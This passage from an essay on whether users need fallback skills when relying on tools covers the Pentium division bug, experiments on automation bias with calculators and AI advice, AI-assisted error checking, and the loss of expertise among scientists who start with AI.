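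Nicely sided mostly with Intel. He noted that nobody else had reported the error after more than a year of worldwide use. If a million people had used their machines as IBM supposed, there would have been about 40,000 wrong divisions a day. The lack of other reports doesn't refute IBM, though, because most of those errors would have been too small to notice. In IBM's own example, a contractor's annual income after tax comes out as $43,690.53 instead of $43,690.67. Edelman thought it might not be feasible to evaluate the risk.

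Even the highest of these estimates supports the calculator objection. Few people could do 400 long divisions with seven-digit numbers by hand and make only one mistake, and for ordinary sums the Pentium made errors millions of times less often than that. As with a pocket calculator, using the faulty chip was better than dividing by hand, even if nobody caught its errors. The exceptions were people like Nicely, whose work needed more accurate results than anyone could calculate by hand.

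### The recall and formal verification

Intel at first offered replacements only to customers who could convince it that they needed the accuracy. This angered users more than the error had, and on 20 December the company agreed to replace any faulty chip on request. In January 1995 it announced a $475 million charge. Nicely considered the recall excessive. He thought that fewer than 1% of users would ever be affected and that correcting the flaw was not worth more than $100 million.

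Meanwhile, Coe, Mathisen and others worked with Intel engineers, mostly by email, on software that avoided the fault. It checked each divisor for the dangerous patterns and, if it found one, multiplied both numbers by 15/16 before dividing. This left the quotient unchanged but moved the divisor away from those patterns. Intel's correction to the chip was simpler. Shirriff found that Intel had filled every unused cell in the table with 2, which removed the jagged boundary and made the table's circuitry about a third smaller.

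The larger change was that manufacturers made much more use of mathematical proof, or formal verification, to check their designs. In 1996 researchers published a method suited to dividers like the Pentium's. Intel later used proofs on the Pentium 4 and found several faults that might have led to another recall. By 2008 it was using formal verification as the main check on a new processor design. The Pentium had reached the market without such a proof, so the computer division people now trust is partly a result of the bug.

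### Whether the system worked

On the most favourable reading, the safeguards worked. Nicely found the error because he had designed his project to compare its results with published counts and with other machines. The correct answers were beyond serious dispute. The 486 was an independent check because it divided by an older method without a lookup table. A second and a third Pentium gave the same wrong result, which suggested that the fault was in the chip's design.

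The error was also easier to catch because the same two numbers gave the same wrong answer every time. This let Nicely narrow down the search, Mathisen confirm the result from Norway, and Coe reconstruct the divider. Shirriff contrasts the Pentium's error with a fault in Intel's earlier 386 chip, some copies of which multiplied wrongly only at certain temperatures, voltages and speeds. A fault like that is much harder for an outsider to prove.

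Critics can answer that all this depended on one unusual user. There are nearly 1.9 billion pairs of twin primes below a trillion, so Nicely's sum needed about 3.7 billion reciprocals. At the error rate Intel gave, that many divisions had only about a one-in-three chance of including a faulty one. He planned to go much further and would probably have hit an error eventually, but few other people were doing billions of divisions, to 19 digits, on several kinds of computer at once. He later left two faulty machines in public use at his workplace and offered a reward to anyone who found an error in ordinary work, but nobody claimed it in five years.

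Shirriff points out that the error was too rare for Intel to find before shipping the chip and only just common enough for a single customer to find afterwards. If it had been a thousand times rarer, the faulty chips might have stayed in use until people threw them away. That would have done little harm, because the error would have affected so few calculations. The worry that such errors are caught by luck is stronger for tools whose rare errors can be large. Nicely has since encountered more than fifty other machine errors, most of them caused by faulty memory or disks. In several cases, he suspected an error only because a second machine gave a different result.

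The case shows that a few skilled people can protect everyone else if they have something independent to compare with and a reason to compare. Nicely's reason was unrelated to checking Intel's chips. Intel had both the skill and a reason, and it also found the fault, but had little incentive to announce it. Relying on a few experts therefore works better if some of them do not work for the manufacturer.

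Hand arithmetic played almost no part in catching the bug. Someone could have confirmed by hand that the Pentium's value for 1 ÷ 824,633,702,441 was wrong, since the error appears around the ninth significant digit, but only after computers had found which of several billion divisions to try. Nicely needed to know how much rounding error to expect and how to isolate a fault, and Coe needed to know how engineers build dividers. Pocket calculators replaced neither of those skills, although both men had to understand what division is to use them.

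## Whether users notice when the tool is wrong

Thomas Nicely caught the Pentium's division error because he had other results to compare with. Most people who use a calculator accept the answer without checking it, but defenders of the calculator objection tend to assume that they would notice a wrong answer too.

### A calculator that gave wrong answers

LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, tested whether people notice a calculator's errors in three studies with 482 undergraduates at two American universities. The students, who thought they were trying out a tutoring program, solved arithmetic problems with an on-screen calculator. For most of them, it showed wrong answers to certain problems. In the first study it added 15% to two answers, so 1994 − 1942 came out as 60 instead of 52. In the other two it added 120% and also made errors that broke a rule, such as showing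 a negative answer to −9 × −7.

The researchers looked for suspicion by recording whether a student typed the sum in again, overrode the display and entered the right answer, or mentioned a problem with the calculator when asked for comments at the end. The table combines the first two measures and covers only students who used the calculator for that sum. The last column comes from the third study, which offered a prize.

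| Sum | Right answer | Answer shown | Suspicious, no prize | Suspicious, prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 − 1942 | 52 | 60 | 20 of 94 (21%) | not tested |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | 648 | 8 of 109 (7%) | not tested |
| 1994 − 1942 | 52 | 114 | 53 of 87 (61%) | 53 of 96 (55%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | about 1,240 | 16 of 110 (15%) | 28 of 94 (30%) |
| −9 × −7 | 63 | −63 | 42 of 72 (58%) | 29 of 75 (39%) |
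| 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | 3.45 | 26 of 99 (26%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |

Only four of the 120 students who saw wrong answers in the first study mentioned the errors at the end. In the later studies, 47 of 120 and 54 of 122 did.

Some students got the first two sums in the table as bare numbers and others got them as stories, such as finding the age in 1994 of a grandmother born in 1942. When LaCour and colleagues compared the studies, they found that the larger errors significantly raised suspicion only among students who got the stories. An answer of 114 is hard to believe as a grandmother's age but unremarkable as a bare number. Students who scored higher on a 28-question numeracy test were also more suspicious, though they used the calculator as readily as everyone else.

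Students in the top 15% had a chance to win a $5 gift card. Scores on the numeracy questions were higher in that study, but suspicion did not rise significantly. The twelve cards were worth about 50 cents per student, so the result is little evidence of what people do when they stand to lose something from an error.

The figures leave out students who did the sum without the calculator, some of whom would surely have spotted the error. The studies also had no comparison group who had grown up without calculators, so they cannot show that calculators caused the inattention. The researchers mention classroom research from as early as 1982 in which pupils almost never estimated an answer before calculating. Two earlier projects, in 1984 and 1998, also used calculators that gave wrong answers to see how far numerate people would defer to them.

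The results weaken the calculator objection less than they seem to, because real calculators do not add 15% to their answers. But they show that calculators are safe mainly because they are almost never wrong, and only slightly because their users would notice. Users can also make mistakes of their own. In one extra problem, the students had to simplify −5.25². By convention the squaring is done before the minus sign is applied, so the answer is negative. Only 7 of 120 students got it right, even though the calculator was not set to give a wrong answer.

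### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's output and discount information that contradicts it. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people act on a wrong output, from errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem because the system missed it. A student who wrote down 60 made an error of commission.

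Deferring to a machine is often sensible. Suppose someone's mental arithmetic is wrong one time in ten and their calculator is wrong one time in a million. When the two disagree, the odds are about 100,000 to one that the person made the mistake. LaCour's students had used working calculators for years, so it was reasonable for them to doubt themselves first. But if the tool is also wrong one time in ten, the odds are even, and a disagreement is a good reason to check.

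The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI.

People may resist bad advice better if they have already formed an opinion. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made their own identification before they saw the AI's advice. Members of the American public then switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0% of cases, and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, did so in 3.9%. These rates are much lower than in experiments where people can consult the AI from the start, but the tasks differ too much for a firm comparison.

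### Experts checking AI advice

A defender can object that students earning course credit have little reason to check the tool. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) supports this objection. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did a task from their own work.

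Some experiments with doctors are less reassuring. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Skill gave substantial protection, which supports the critics, but even the most experienced readers lost nearly half their accuracy.

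Doctors also miss errors in written advice. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, who gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. On average, the physicians left two thirds of the faulty drafts uncorrected, and only one physician addressed all four. Afterwards, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

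*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and were free to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning against 84.9% in the other group, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. No group worked without AI, so some of the gap may come from lacking good advice on those three cases rather than from being misled.

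Scientists seem to need more than the finished product to notice when an AI tool is wrong. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) had an AI system write a research paper, then altered the paper so that it misrepresented the system's results. Four reviewers spent up to an hour each on the paper and its code. Together they found one of the planted errors.

People do better when they expect mistakes and have already judged the material themselves. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 experienced teachers score teaching videos, then showed them an AI's scores and told them the AI could be wrong. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The teachers rated how far they agreed with each score. Given one altered score and one unaltered one, these ratings would identify the altered one about 77% of the time, compared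 with 50% by chance. The researchers excluded errors that could not be verified from the video, so this is close to a best case.

### Fluent prose and stated confidence

Many critics expect a language model's fluent prose to make its errors harder to catch than a calculator's. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for accepting an AI's answer in place of one's own reasoning. Participants in their experiments worked on reasoning puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Some could consult a chatbot that the researchers had set to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one.

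*Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (Wharton Executive Education, 2026) reports that people with access to a chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. They were also more confident in their answers, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that 359 people in an experiment followed the chatbot's correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

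Nave contrasts this with the calculator, which he says takes over a specific task "while human reasoning stays in charge". LaCour's results suggest the contrast is too simple. When the calculator showed 60 for 1994 − 1942, 79% of its users showed no suspicion, even though it had offered no prose or reassurance. The two experiments measured different things, so their similar figures are partly a coincidence, but people clearly don't need fluent language to accept a wrong answer.

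It is still uncertain whether fluency makes errors harder to notice. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern but found no study that had tested it directly. Shaw and Nave's chatbot always sounded confident, so their results cannot show how people would have treated the same wrong answers if it had expressed doubt. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that having a system explain its recommendations does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong ones.

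Feedback probably helps users catch errors more than money does. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some of the 450 participants received a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that they rejected faulty advice 42% of the time, against 20% for participants without the bonus and feedback. The experiment combined the two, but a prize alone did nothing for LaCour's students, so feedback probably explains most of the improvement. Another research team used a model that was usually wrong on their questions. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that paying participants raised their accuracy from 9% to 16%, still well below the 27% that people managed without AI.

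### What makes an error detectable

To notice an error, people need something that conflicts with the output. This may be their own expectation, which is more likely to expose large errors than small ones. Someone who expects 6,766 ÷ 12 to be between 300 and 1,000 will accept the wrong answer 648 but question 1,240. Only 15% of LaCour's students questioned 1,240 when there was no prize, so most of them probably had no range in mind. Software that checks ranges has a similar weakness. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) tested ways of finding wrong values in data extracted from scientific papers. Range checks caught only 38% of mistakes in the units, because the rest still gave plausible values.

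Checking an answer by a second method can expose errors of any size. The children's science magazine Double Helix points out that when subtracting 1942 from 1994, the last digits rule out a round number like 60. They would also rule out 114. In the extracted data, testing whether a value fitted others in the same record caught 82% of the errors where those other values were available. Most records lacked them, so the test caught only a third of all the errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to check independently, so a second method has to be easy to use as well as available.

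When users quickly see the results of relying on a tool, they discover errors they weren't looking for and learn how much checking the tool needs. If the results take years to appear, users may have switched to another tool before they learn this about the first.

Repeatability mostly helps people who already suspect an error. Because a faulty Pentium always gave the same wrong quotient, strangers in other countries could confirm Nicely's report. But repetition can also falsely reassure people. LaCour's calculator gave the same wrong answer however often a student typed the sum, which may have convinced some students that they were right to trust it. When a student mistypes a sum, retyping it usually gives a different answer, which reveals the mistake.

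### Four errors compared

The mistyped number and the wrong table entry below are the earlier examples from multiplying 2.37 by 48.6.

| Error | Size | Second route | Feedback | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistyped number (2.73 for 2.37) | 132.7 instead of 115.2, plausible at a glance | Last digits, or typing it again: seconds | Often within days, from a bill or a measurement | Usually disappears on retyping |
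| Wrong table entry (0.3477 for 0.3747) | 108.2 instead of 115.2, plausible at a glance | Neighbouring entries: seconds | Depends on the job | Same for every reader, so one can warn the rest |
| Invented citation | Looks like a real one | Searching for the paper: minutes | When a reader tries to find it | Stays on the page, though asking again may produce a different one |
| Subtly wrong analysis | May be large but plausible | Redoing the analysis: days or more | Years, or never | Rerunning the code gives the same wrong result |

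Invented citations are the error people most often associate with language models, and they are among the easier ones to catch. Anyone can search for the paper, and failing to find it is strong evidence that it does not exist. These citations go unnoticed because nobody searches for the paper. A citation to a real paper that does not support the claim is harder to catch, because someone has to read the paper.

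The wrong analysis does badly on all four features. Suppose an AI system analyses a trial with 100 patients on a drug and 100 on a placebo. Thirty patients stop taking the drug because it isn't helping them, and ten stop taking the placebo. The system leaves everyone who quit out of the analysis. Among the rest, 35 of 70 improved on the drug and 36 of 90 on the placebo, so the drug appears to win by 50% to 40%. If the patients who quit are counted as not improved, the result is 35% to 36%, and the drug shows no benefit. Both 50% and 40% are believable, the division is correct, and rerunning the code gives the same numbers. A reader can catch the error only by asking what happened to the missing patients, which requires knowing how to analyse trials.

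Noticing that the answer to a multiplication is wrong takes much less skill than working it out, but the skill of noticing that an analysis is wrong is hard to separate from the ability to do one.

### Checking with a second model

If people are poor at catching errors, another AI system could do it for them. In the *DiscoveryAgent* experiment, four other reviewers who could also question an AI with access to the complete research record found an average of 3.5 planted errors each, against 0.25 for the reviewers with only the paper and code. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of them with deliberate errors. Some physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light showing how three models from different families rated each recommendation. They scored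 7.6 points higher than the others, though the true benefit could plausibly be as small as 1.4 points, and the trial cannot separate the effects of the traffic light and the accuracy figure.

Access to the research record seems to matter as much as the second model. Queen and colleagues also gave AI auditors 50 claims from a research report, 25 of which they had altered. They scored the auditors from 0 to 1, rewarding them for catching false claims and penalising false accusations. The best auditor scored 0.965 with the full record and 0.268 with only the report. The planted errors contradicted the record, so comparing the report with the record was a good way to find them. If the original system had dropped the patients who quit and recorded this faithfully, the report and the record would have agreed, and the comparison would not have revealed the mistake.

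Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested AI reviewers without such a record. He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to various AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, so using several models is better than using one. But running the same model three times found no new errors, so a model that checks its own work may miss the same errors again.

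The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported every measure and exclusion, and no system flagged its absence. The best GPT, Claude and Gemini runs and the two commercial tools missed 29, 40, 58, 43 and 70 errors respectively. If their misses had been independent, all five would have missed only about two errors in common (0.29 × 0.40 × 0.58 × 0.43 × 0.70 is about 0.02), but they all missed at least seven. Models learn from much of the same text, and an omission leaves nothing on the page for them to detect. Adding more models of the same kind cannot remove errors that they all miss, and readers may trust those errors more because they have passed every check.

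Litvak did not compare the systems with human reviewers, who might have missed the same seven errors. An AI system judged which comments matched the planted errors, and he only spot-checked its work. He also did not measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments on ten papers, of which at most 71 or so concerned planted errors. The other comments may identify real flaws in the original papers or may be mistaken, and telling which requires someone who understands the subject.

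A second model works well as a first filter, especially if it comes from another developer and has access to how the first one reached its answer. But people still need to be able to judge its objections and ask about what both models left out.

### Testing people at realistic error rates

In the experiments with doctors, between a fifth and a half of the recommendations were wrong. Good tools are wrong much less often, so their users have fewer errors to miss but are probably also less watchful. The experiments use high error rates because low ones would require many more participants. If 2% of outputs are wrong, a scientist who checks 200 of them sees only four errors. Estimating the share of errors that scientists catch to within about five percentage points takes roughly 400 errors, which would require a hundred scientists.

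A study that could settle whether users notice the tool's errors would follow scientists through several months of ordinary work in their own fields. The researchers would plant errors in the tool's output at a low rate, including omissions, and remove them before anyone relied on the results. They would also count false alarms, which *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) does by including a clean copy of each paper in its test. Some scientists, chosen at random, would keep doing one analysis in five themselves, and the rest would always use the tool. Half of each group would also have a second model to check the first.

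If scientists who always used the tool caught as many errors as the others, the defenders would be right that catching errors does not depend on continuing to do the work. If they caught fewer but the second model made up the difference, a machine could replace that part of the skill, at least for the kinds of error in the study. The critics' case would be strongest if the difference remained even with the second model.

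## Whether every scientist must keep the skill

Defenders and critics of the calculator objection disagree about whether everyone who uses a tool needs fallback competence or only a few specialists do. Most students in the calculator experiments accepted wrong answers, and many doctors accepted bad advice from an AI. Defenders can grant this and say that most users don't need to notice errors as long as somebody does. For example, Thomas Nicely noticed the Pentium's fault, and about a million other owners benefited. Critics answer that the person using a result is often the only one in a position to see that it is wrong.

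### Depending on people who know

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argues for relying on specialists. He lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He could look into any one of them, but not all. Suppose A has studied a question and has good evidence for the answer, while B has only good reason to think that A has done so. Hardwig argues that B's belief in the answer is rational, even if B could never follow A's evidence. He also argues that people who insisted on judging everything for themselves would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Even when doctors disagree, he thinks a patient should not read up on the illness and then make their own diagnosis.

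B can also rely on A through other people, for instance by asking a family doctor which cardiologist to trust. Hardwig insists that such a chain must end with somebody who has the evidence. He also holds that B's reasons for trusting A are not evidence for A's claim. Almassi disputes the second claim in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, but on either view B's trust is misplaced if A never looked into the question. If A copied the conclusion from an AI system, and nobody has checked that conclusion or the system's record on similar questions, the chain does not end with anyone who has the evidence.

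Hardwig's condition requires only one informed person. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, gives a reason to want a group whose members work in different ways. The essay *Research Motivations and "The Division of Cognitive Labor"* quotes his example of chemists in 1787, who had to choose between Lavoisier's new chemistry and the old theory that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. Kitcher imagines that the evidence favours phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49 until noon on 23 April, when an experiment reverses the figures. If every chemist backs the likelier theory, nobody works on Lavoisier's until the experiment, and then the whole profession switches to it almost at once.

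A profession can be less likely to establish the right theory if all its members work on the more probable one. Suppose 100 chemists have two theories to choose from, one of which is right. If all 100 worked on the right theory, they would certainly establish it, and 50 would have a 90% chance. If all 100 work on the theory with a probability of 0.51, the profession succeeds 51% of the time. If they split evenly, it succeeds 90% of the time, whichever theory is right. A profession might similarly gain from having some members who work without an AI tool, even if each of them would do better with it.

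It is less clear who would volunteer to keep the skill. *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2010) describes how grants, prizes and prestige lead scientists to spread themselves over different approaches without anyone planning it. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that the spread also depends on institutions inside and outside science. This seems especially true of reserve skills. A chemist who backs an unpopular theory may become famous if it proves right. A scientist who keeps analysing data by hand mostly gets the same answers as everyone else, only later, and earns credit only if the tool fails, so few people will choose that career unless someone pays them to.

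### Sextants at the Naval Academy

Appiah applies the same idea to skills that a tool has replaced. He borrows from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who observed that he could use the word "elm" without being able to tell an elm from a beech, because other people could. Appiah argues that reserve skills, too, often need only "exist somewhere in the system". His example is the US Naval Academy, which brought back basic training in celestial navigation after years of neglect because of fears that someone might jam GPS. Most sailors will never use a sextant, but he thinks a few proficient ones may be enough for a fleet if GPS fails.

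How many officers need to know how to navigate by the stars depends on how satellite navigation fails. A jammed receiver shows no position, so the crew knows there is a problem and can send for an officer with the skill. If someone instead transmits a false signal, the receiver shows a believable but wrong position. An expert on another ship is no help then, because the crew has no reason to ask. An officer who takes star sights every evening would notice a 20-mile error but not a half-mile one, since a sight is usually accurate only to a mile or two.

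A few experts are enough when everyone can see that the tool has failed, but catching silent errors requires someone on each ship who keeps taking sights when nothing seems wrong.

### The person who uses the result

Scientists often resemble the crew with the false signal. In the last section's example, an AI system analyzed a drug trial and left out the patients who quit. The researcher who ran the trial knows that thirty patients stopped taking the drug and may know why, but a specialist who reads only the published percentages knows neither. The reviewers in the *DiscoveryAgent* experiment who lacked the full research record were in the same position as that specialist.

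A case in *Position* (Emami, Willard and colleagues, 2026) supports this view. A specialist in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, had a theorem but had never found time to write it up. Google's Gemini 3 Pro planned and drafted the paper and expanded the proofs over eight rounds of instructions. The specialist noticed that relevant background was missing and corrected a wrong assumption in a lemma, an intermediate result. Emami and colleagues think the same process would probably have failed, or produced a misleading paper, without an expert in charge. That is plausible, but the specialist already knew the theorem and could check the draft against it, which a researcher who asks an AI for a new result can't do. A good referee might also have caught the wrong assumption.

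Users are also badly placed to judge a result because they usually want it to be right. Hardwig adds that a layman may raise a devastating objection, but only someone with the expert's knowledge can tell whether it is devastating. So a user who notices something odd still needs to ask someone who has that knowledge.

That person may be hard to find if scientists in general have lost the skill. In *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?*, Salatino, Scherp and colleagues (2026) fear a generation of scholars who can operate the tools of science but cannot question them. They call their position intentionally exaggerated, but they identify a weakness in the community view, since reviewers come from the same population as users. If reviewers also lose the skill, they will have to rely on AI-generated reviews.

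### Concentrating execution and spreading detection

A compromise would be for a few people to stay able to do the task themselves while everyone stays able to spot errors. This works well for arithmetic, where checking the last digits of a product takes seconds. It also roughly describes the Pentium case, in which Nicely noticed the error and Tim Coe worked out what the chip was doing.

Relying on specialists works less well in a cockpit. The pilots in NASA's simulator often noticed failures that they couldn't diagnose, and a pilot in the air cannot wait for a specialist. A scientist usually can, so noticing a problem and asking for help will often be enough.

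Data analysis is harder because the two skills are so closely linked there. Still, some of what an analyst knows is easy to teach. Someone who has never analysed a trial can learn to count the patients and, if 100 people started on the drug but the results cover 70, to ask about the other 30. Experts can turn many common mistakes into questions like this, but only mistakes that somebody already understands, and the user still has to judge the answer. The system might say it excluded the 30 because they took too little of the drug to show an effect. A beginner could find that reasonable, while an experienced analyst would see that people who quit because a drug isn't helping them are evidence about the drug.

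### What a reserve needs

If a discipline leaves the full skill to a few people, they are useful only if there are enough of them, others can find them, they have access to the material, they stay in practice, and new members keep joining.

It is hard to identify the specialists who still have the skill. Hardwig concedes that nobody can rationally defer to experts without some way of finding out who they are, and that a layman can spot only the more obvious quacks. As users lose the skill, fewer of them can tell a real specialist from someone who privately uses the same tool. This worry is realistic. In a pilot study for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 35% of the paid participants who were told to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. The researchers could be sure that participants had complied only after moving to another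 recruitment platform and recording everyone's screens. A discipline would likewise have to test its reserve members without the tool.

Access means having whatever the work requires. A navigator needs a sextant, an accurate clock and a printed almanac on board. An analyst needs the raw data, the code and permission to use both.

Reserve members also have to practise, like Bainbridge's plant operators. In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Goedecke suggests that programmers may one day spend 20% of their time studying their code by hand, much as doctors attend courses. At that rate, practice would take the equivalent of 100 full-time posts in a reserve of 500 people.

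Any small group that depends on a few enthusiasts has trouble finding new members. *The Research Guide* (Samsonau and Pearce, 2026) describes this problem among people who teach research to school pupils and undergraduates. When the teacher behind a successful programme retires, there is no profession from which to hire a successor, and the programme typically shrinks or ends.

Even one expert can make it seem that a skill has survived, so it is easy to overlook how many papers the remaining experts can check. Suppose a field publishes 100,000 papers a year and 500 specialists each check 20 of them. Together they cover 10%. If AI triples the number of papers, the same people cover 3.3%. A tripling is plausible. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used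 AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, although productive scientists may also be quicker to adopt it.

Whether 10% is enough depends on the error. Suppose a fault in the tool spoils one paper in a thousand, or 100 papers a year, and specialists recognise it in half of the affected papers they check. Each affected paper then has a 5% chance of exposing the fault, and the chance that none of them does is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If the specialists share their results, they will almost certainly find the fault within a year. But a mistake in only one paper has a 95% chance of going unnoticed. A small reserve of specialists can therefore check a tool much more reliably than it can check any single result, and readers of a particular paper still depend on whoever wrote it.

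The reserve might also have to rebuild the profession. If each specialist trains five newcomers every four years, and the newcomers then do the same, 500 people become 3,000 after four years, 18,000 after eight and 108,000 after twelve. At that rate, a reserve of 500 would pass 50,000 within twelve years, and a reserve of 50 within sixteen. These figures are optimistic because not everyone can teach, but even a tiny reserve could probably restart a profession, but slowly.

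### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Hardly any scientists need to keep the skill of finding logarithms by hand, because anyone who knows the definition can rebuild the table. The logarithm of 2.37 is the power to which 10 must be raised to give 2.37. The square root of 10 is 10^0.5, or 3.162, and the square root of that is 10^0.25, or 1.778. Since 2.37 lies between them, the next power to try is the one halfway, 0.375. Multiplying 3.162 by 1.778 and taking the square root gives 2.371, so the logarithm of 2.37 is slightly less than 0.375. More halving leads to the 0.3747 in the printed table.

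Other skills exist only in people. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that designing nuclear weapons is one of them. Designers depend on judgment they acquire from experience and older colleagues, and no document fully records it. If design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded, the world would in a qualified sense have uninvented nuclear weapons, and a later team would have to reinvent part of the craft. The loss would be partial, because the team would still have the physics and know that a bomb can work.

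Laboratory science has a lot of this knowledge. Bisht and colleagues give the example of solid battery materials. Practitioners know which recipes reliably produce impurities that the published instructions don't mention, and which measurements reflect the shape of the sample more than the material. They also know which candidates several groups have tried and quietly dropped. An experienced researcher can see that a curve has the wrong shape without being able to say exactly why.

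Some of this is unwritten only because journals seldom publish failures. Bisht and colleagues mention a 2016 experiment in which Raccuglia and colleagues trained a program on unpublished records of failed attempts to make certain crystals. The trials it selected did better than those chosen by experienced chemists. Better records could preserve part of what a reserve knows, but the rest survives only while experienced people keep doing the work alongside learners. Data analysis falls in between, because textbooks explain the methods but are less help in recognising a result that looks too clean.

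### Beginners who start with AI

As members retire, a reserve of scientists who can work without AI will have to recruit people who learned their subject with it. These recruits may never have learned to work without AI, a danger called never-skilling.

Shen and Tamkin tested this with 52 programmers. More than half had at least seven years' experience, although Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, described them as mostly junior in a summary. All knew Python, but none had used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that keeps printing while other functions run, and a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

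The quiz tested whether people could find errors, read code and understand the concepts, because Shen and Tamkin wanted to measure the skills needed to supervise AI. Nobody had to write code, so the quiz was closer to a test of detection skill than of execution skill.

Programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which Shen and Tamkin call a 17% difference, though it is nearer 15%. On average the AI did not make people significantly faster, but everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time. The score gap was widest on the questions about finding errors, probably because people without AI had made and fixed more errors. The researchers had not planned that comparison, though.

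This counts against the compromise, since programmers who could hand over the execution became worse at detection. But their quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on how they used the AI. Four people who let it write everything averaged 39%. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%. Two who let it write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. If those two are typical, people can learn to check work they haven't done, as the compromise requires. But two people are very weak evidence, and they chose their own way of working, so they may just have been better programmers.

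Goedecke accepts that people who hand over a task learn less from it, but doubts that they learn less overall. He notes that half of the AI group spent most of their time retyping the assistant's code, and that the others were 25% faster than people without AI. GPT-4o was also an old model by then. If a programmer learns 75% as much from each task but does a third more tasks, they learn the same amount in total. The 75% is his illustration, and he says he doesn't know whether the extra tasks make up for the loss. For people who learn almost nothing from a task they hand over, no realistic number of extra tasks would make up for it.

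Learning a skill also requires people to keep trying when it is difficult. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI help affects this persistence in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States, recruited online. In the first, people solved 12 fraction problems, and some could use a chatbot that already had each solution. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People could skip any problem. The second experiment repeated this with a test beforehand, and the third used SAT practice reading questions. The table gives results for the final problems, which everyone did without AI.

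| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues dropped people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone with a chatbot could pass that filter without understanding fractions. Exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it. When the second experiment used the earlier test as the filter, the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

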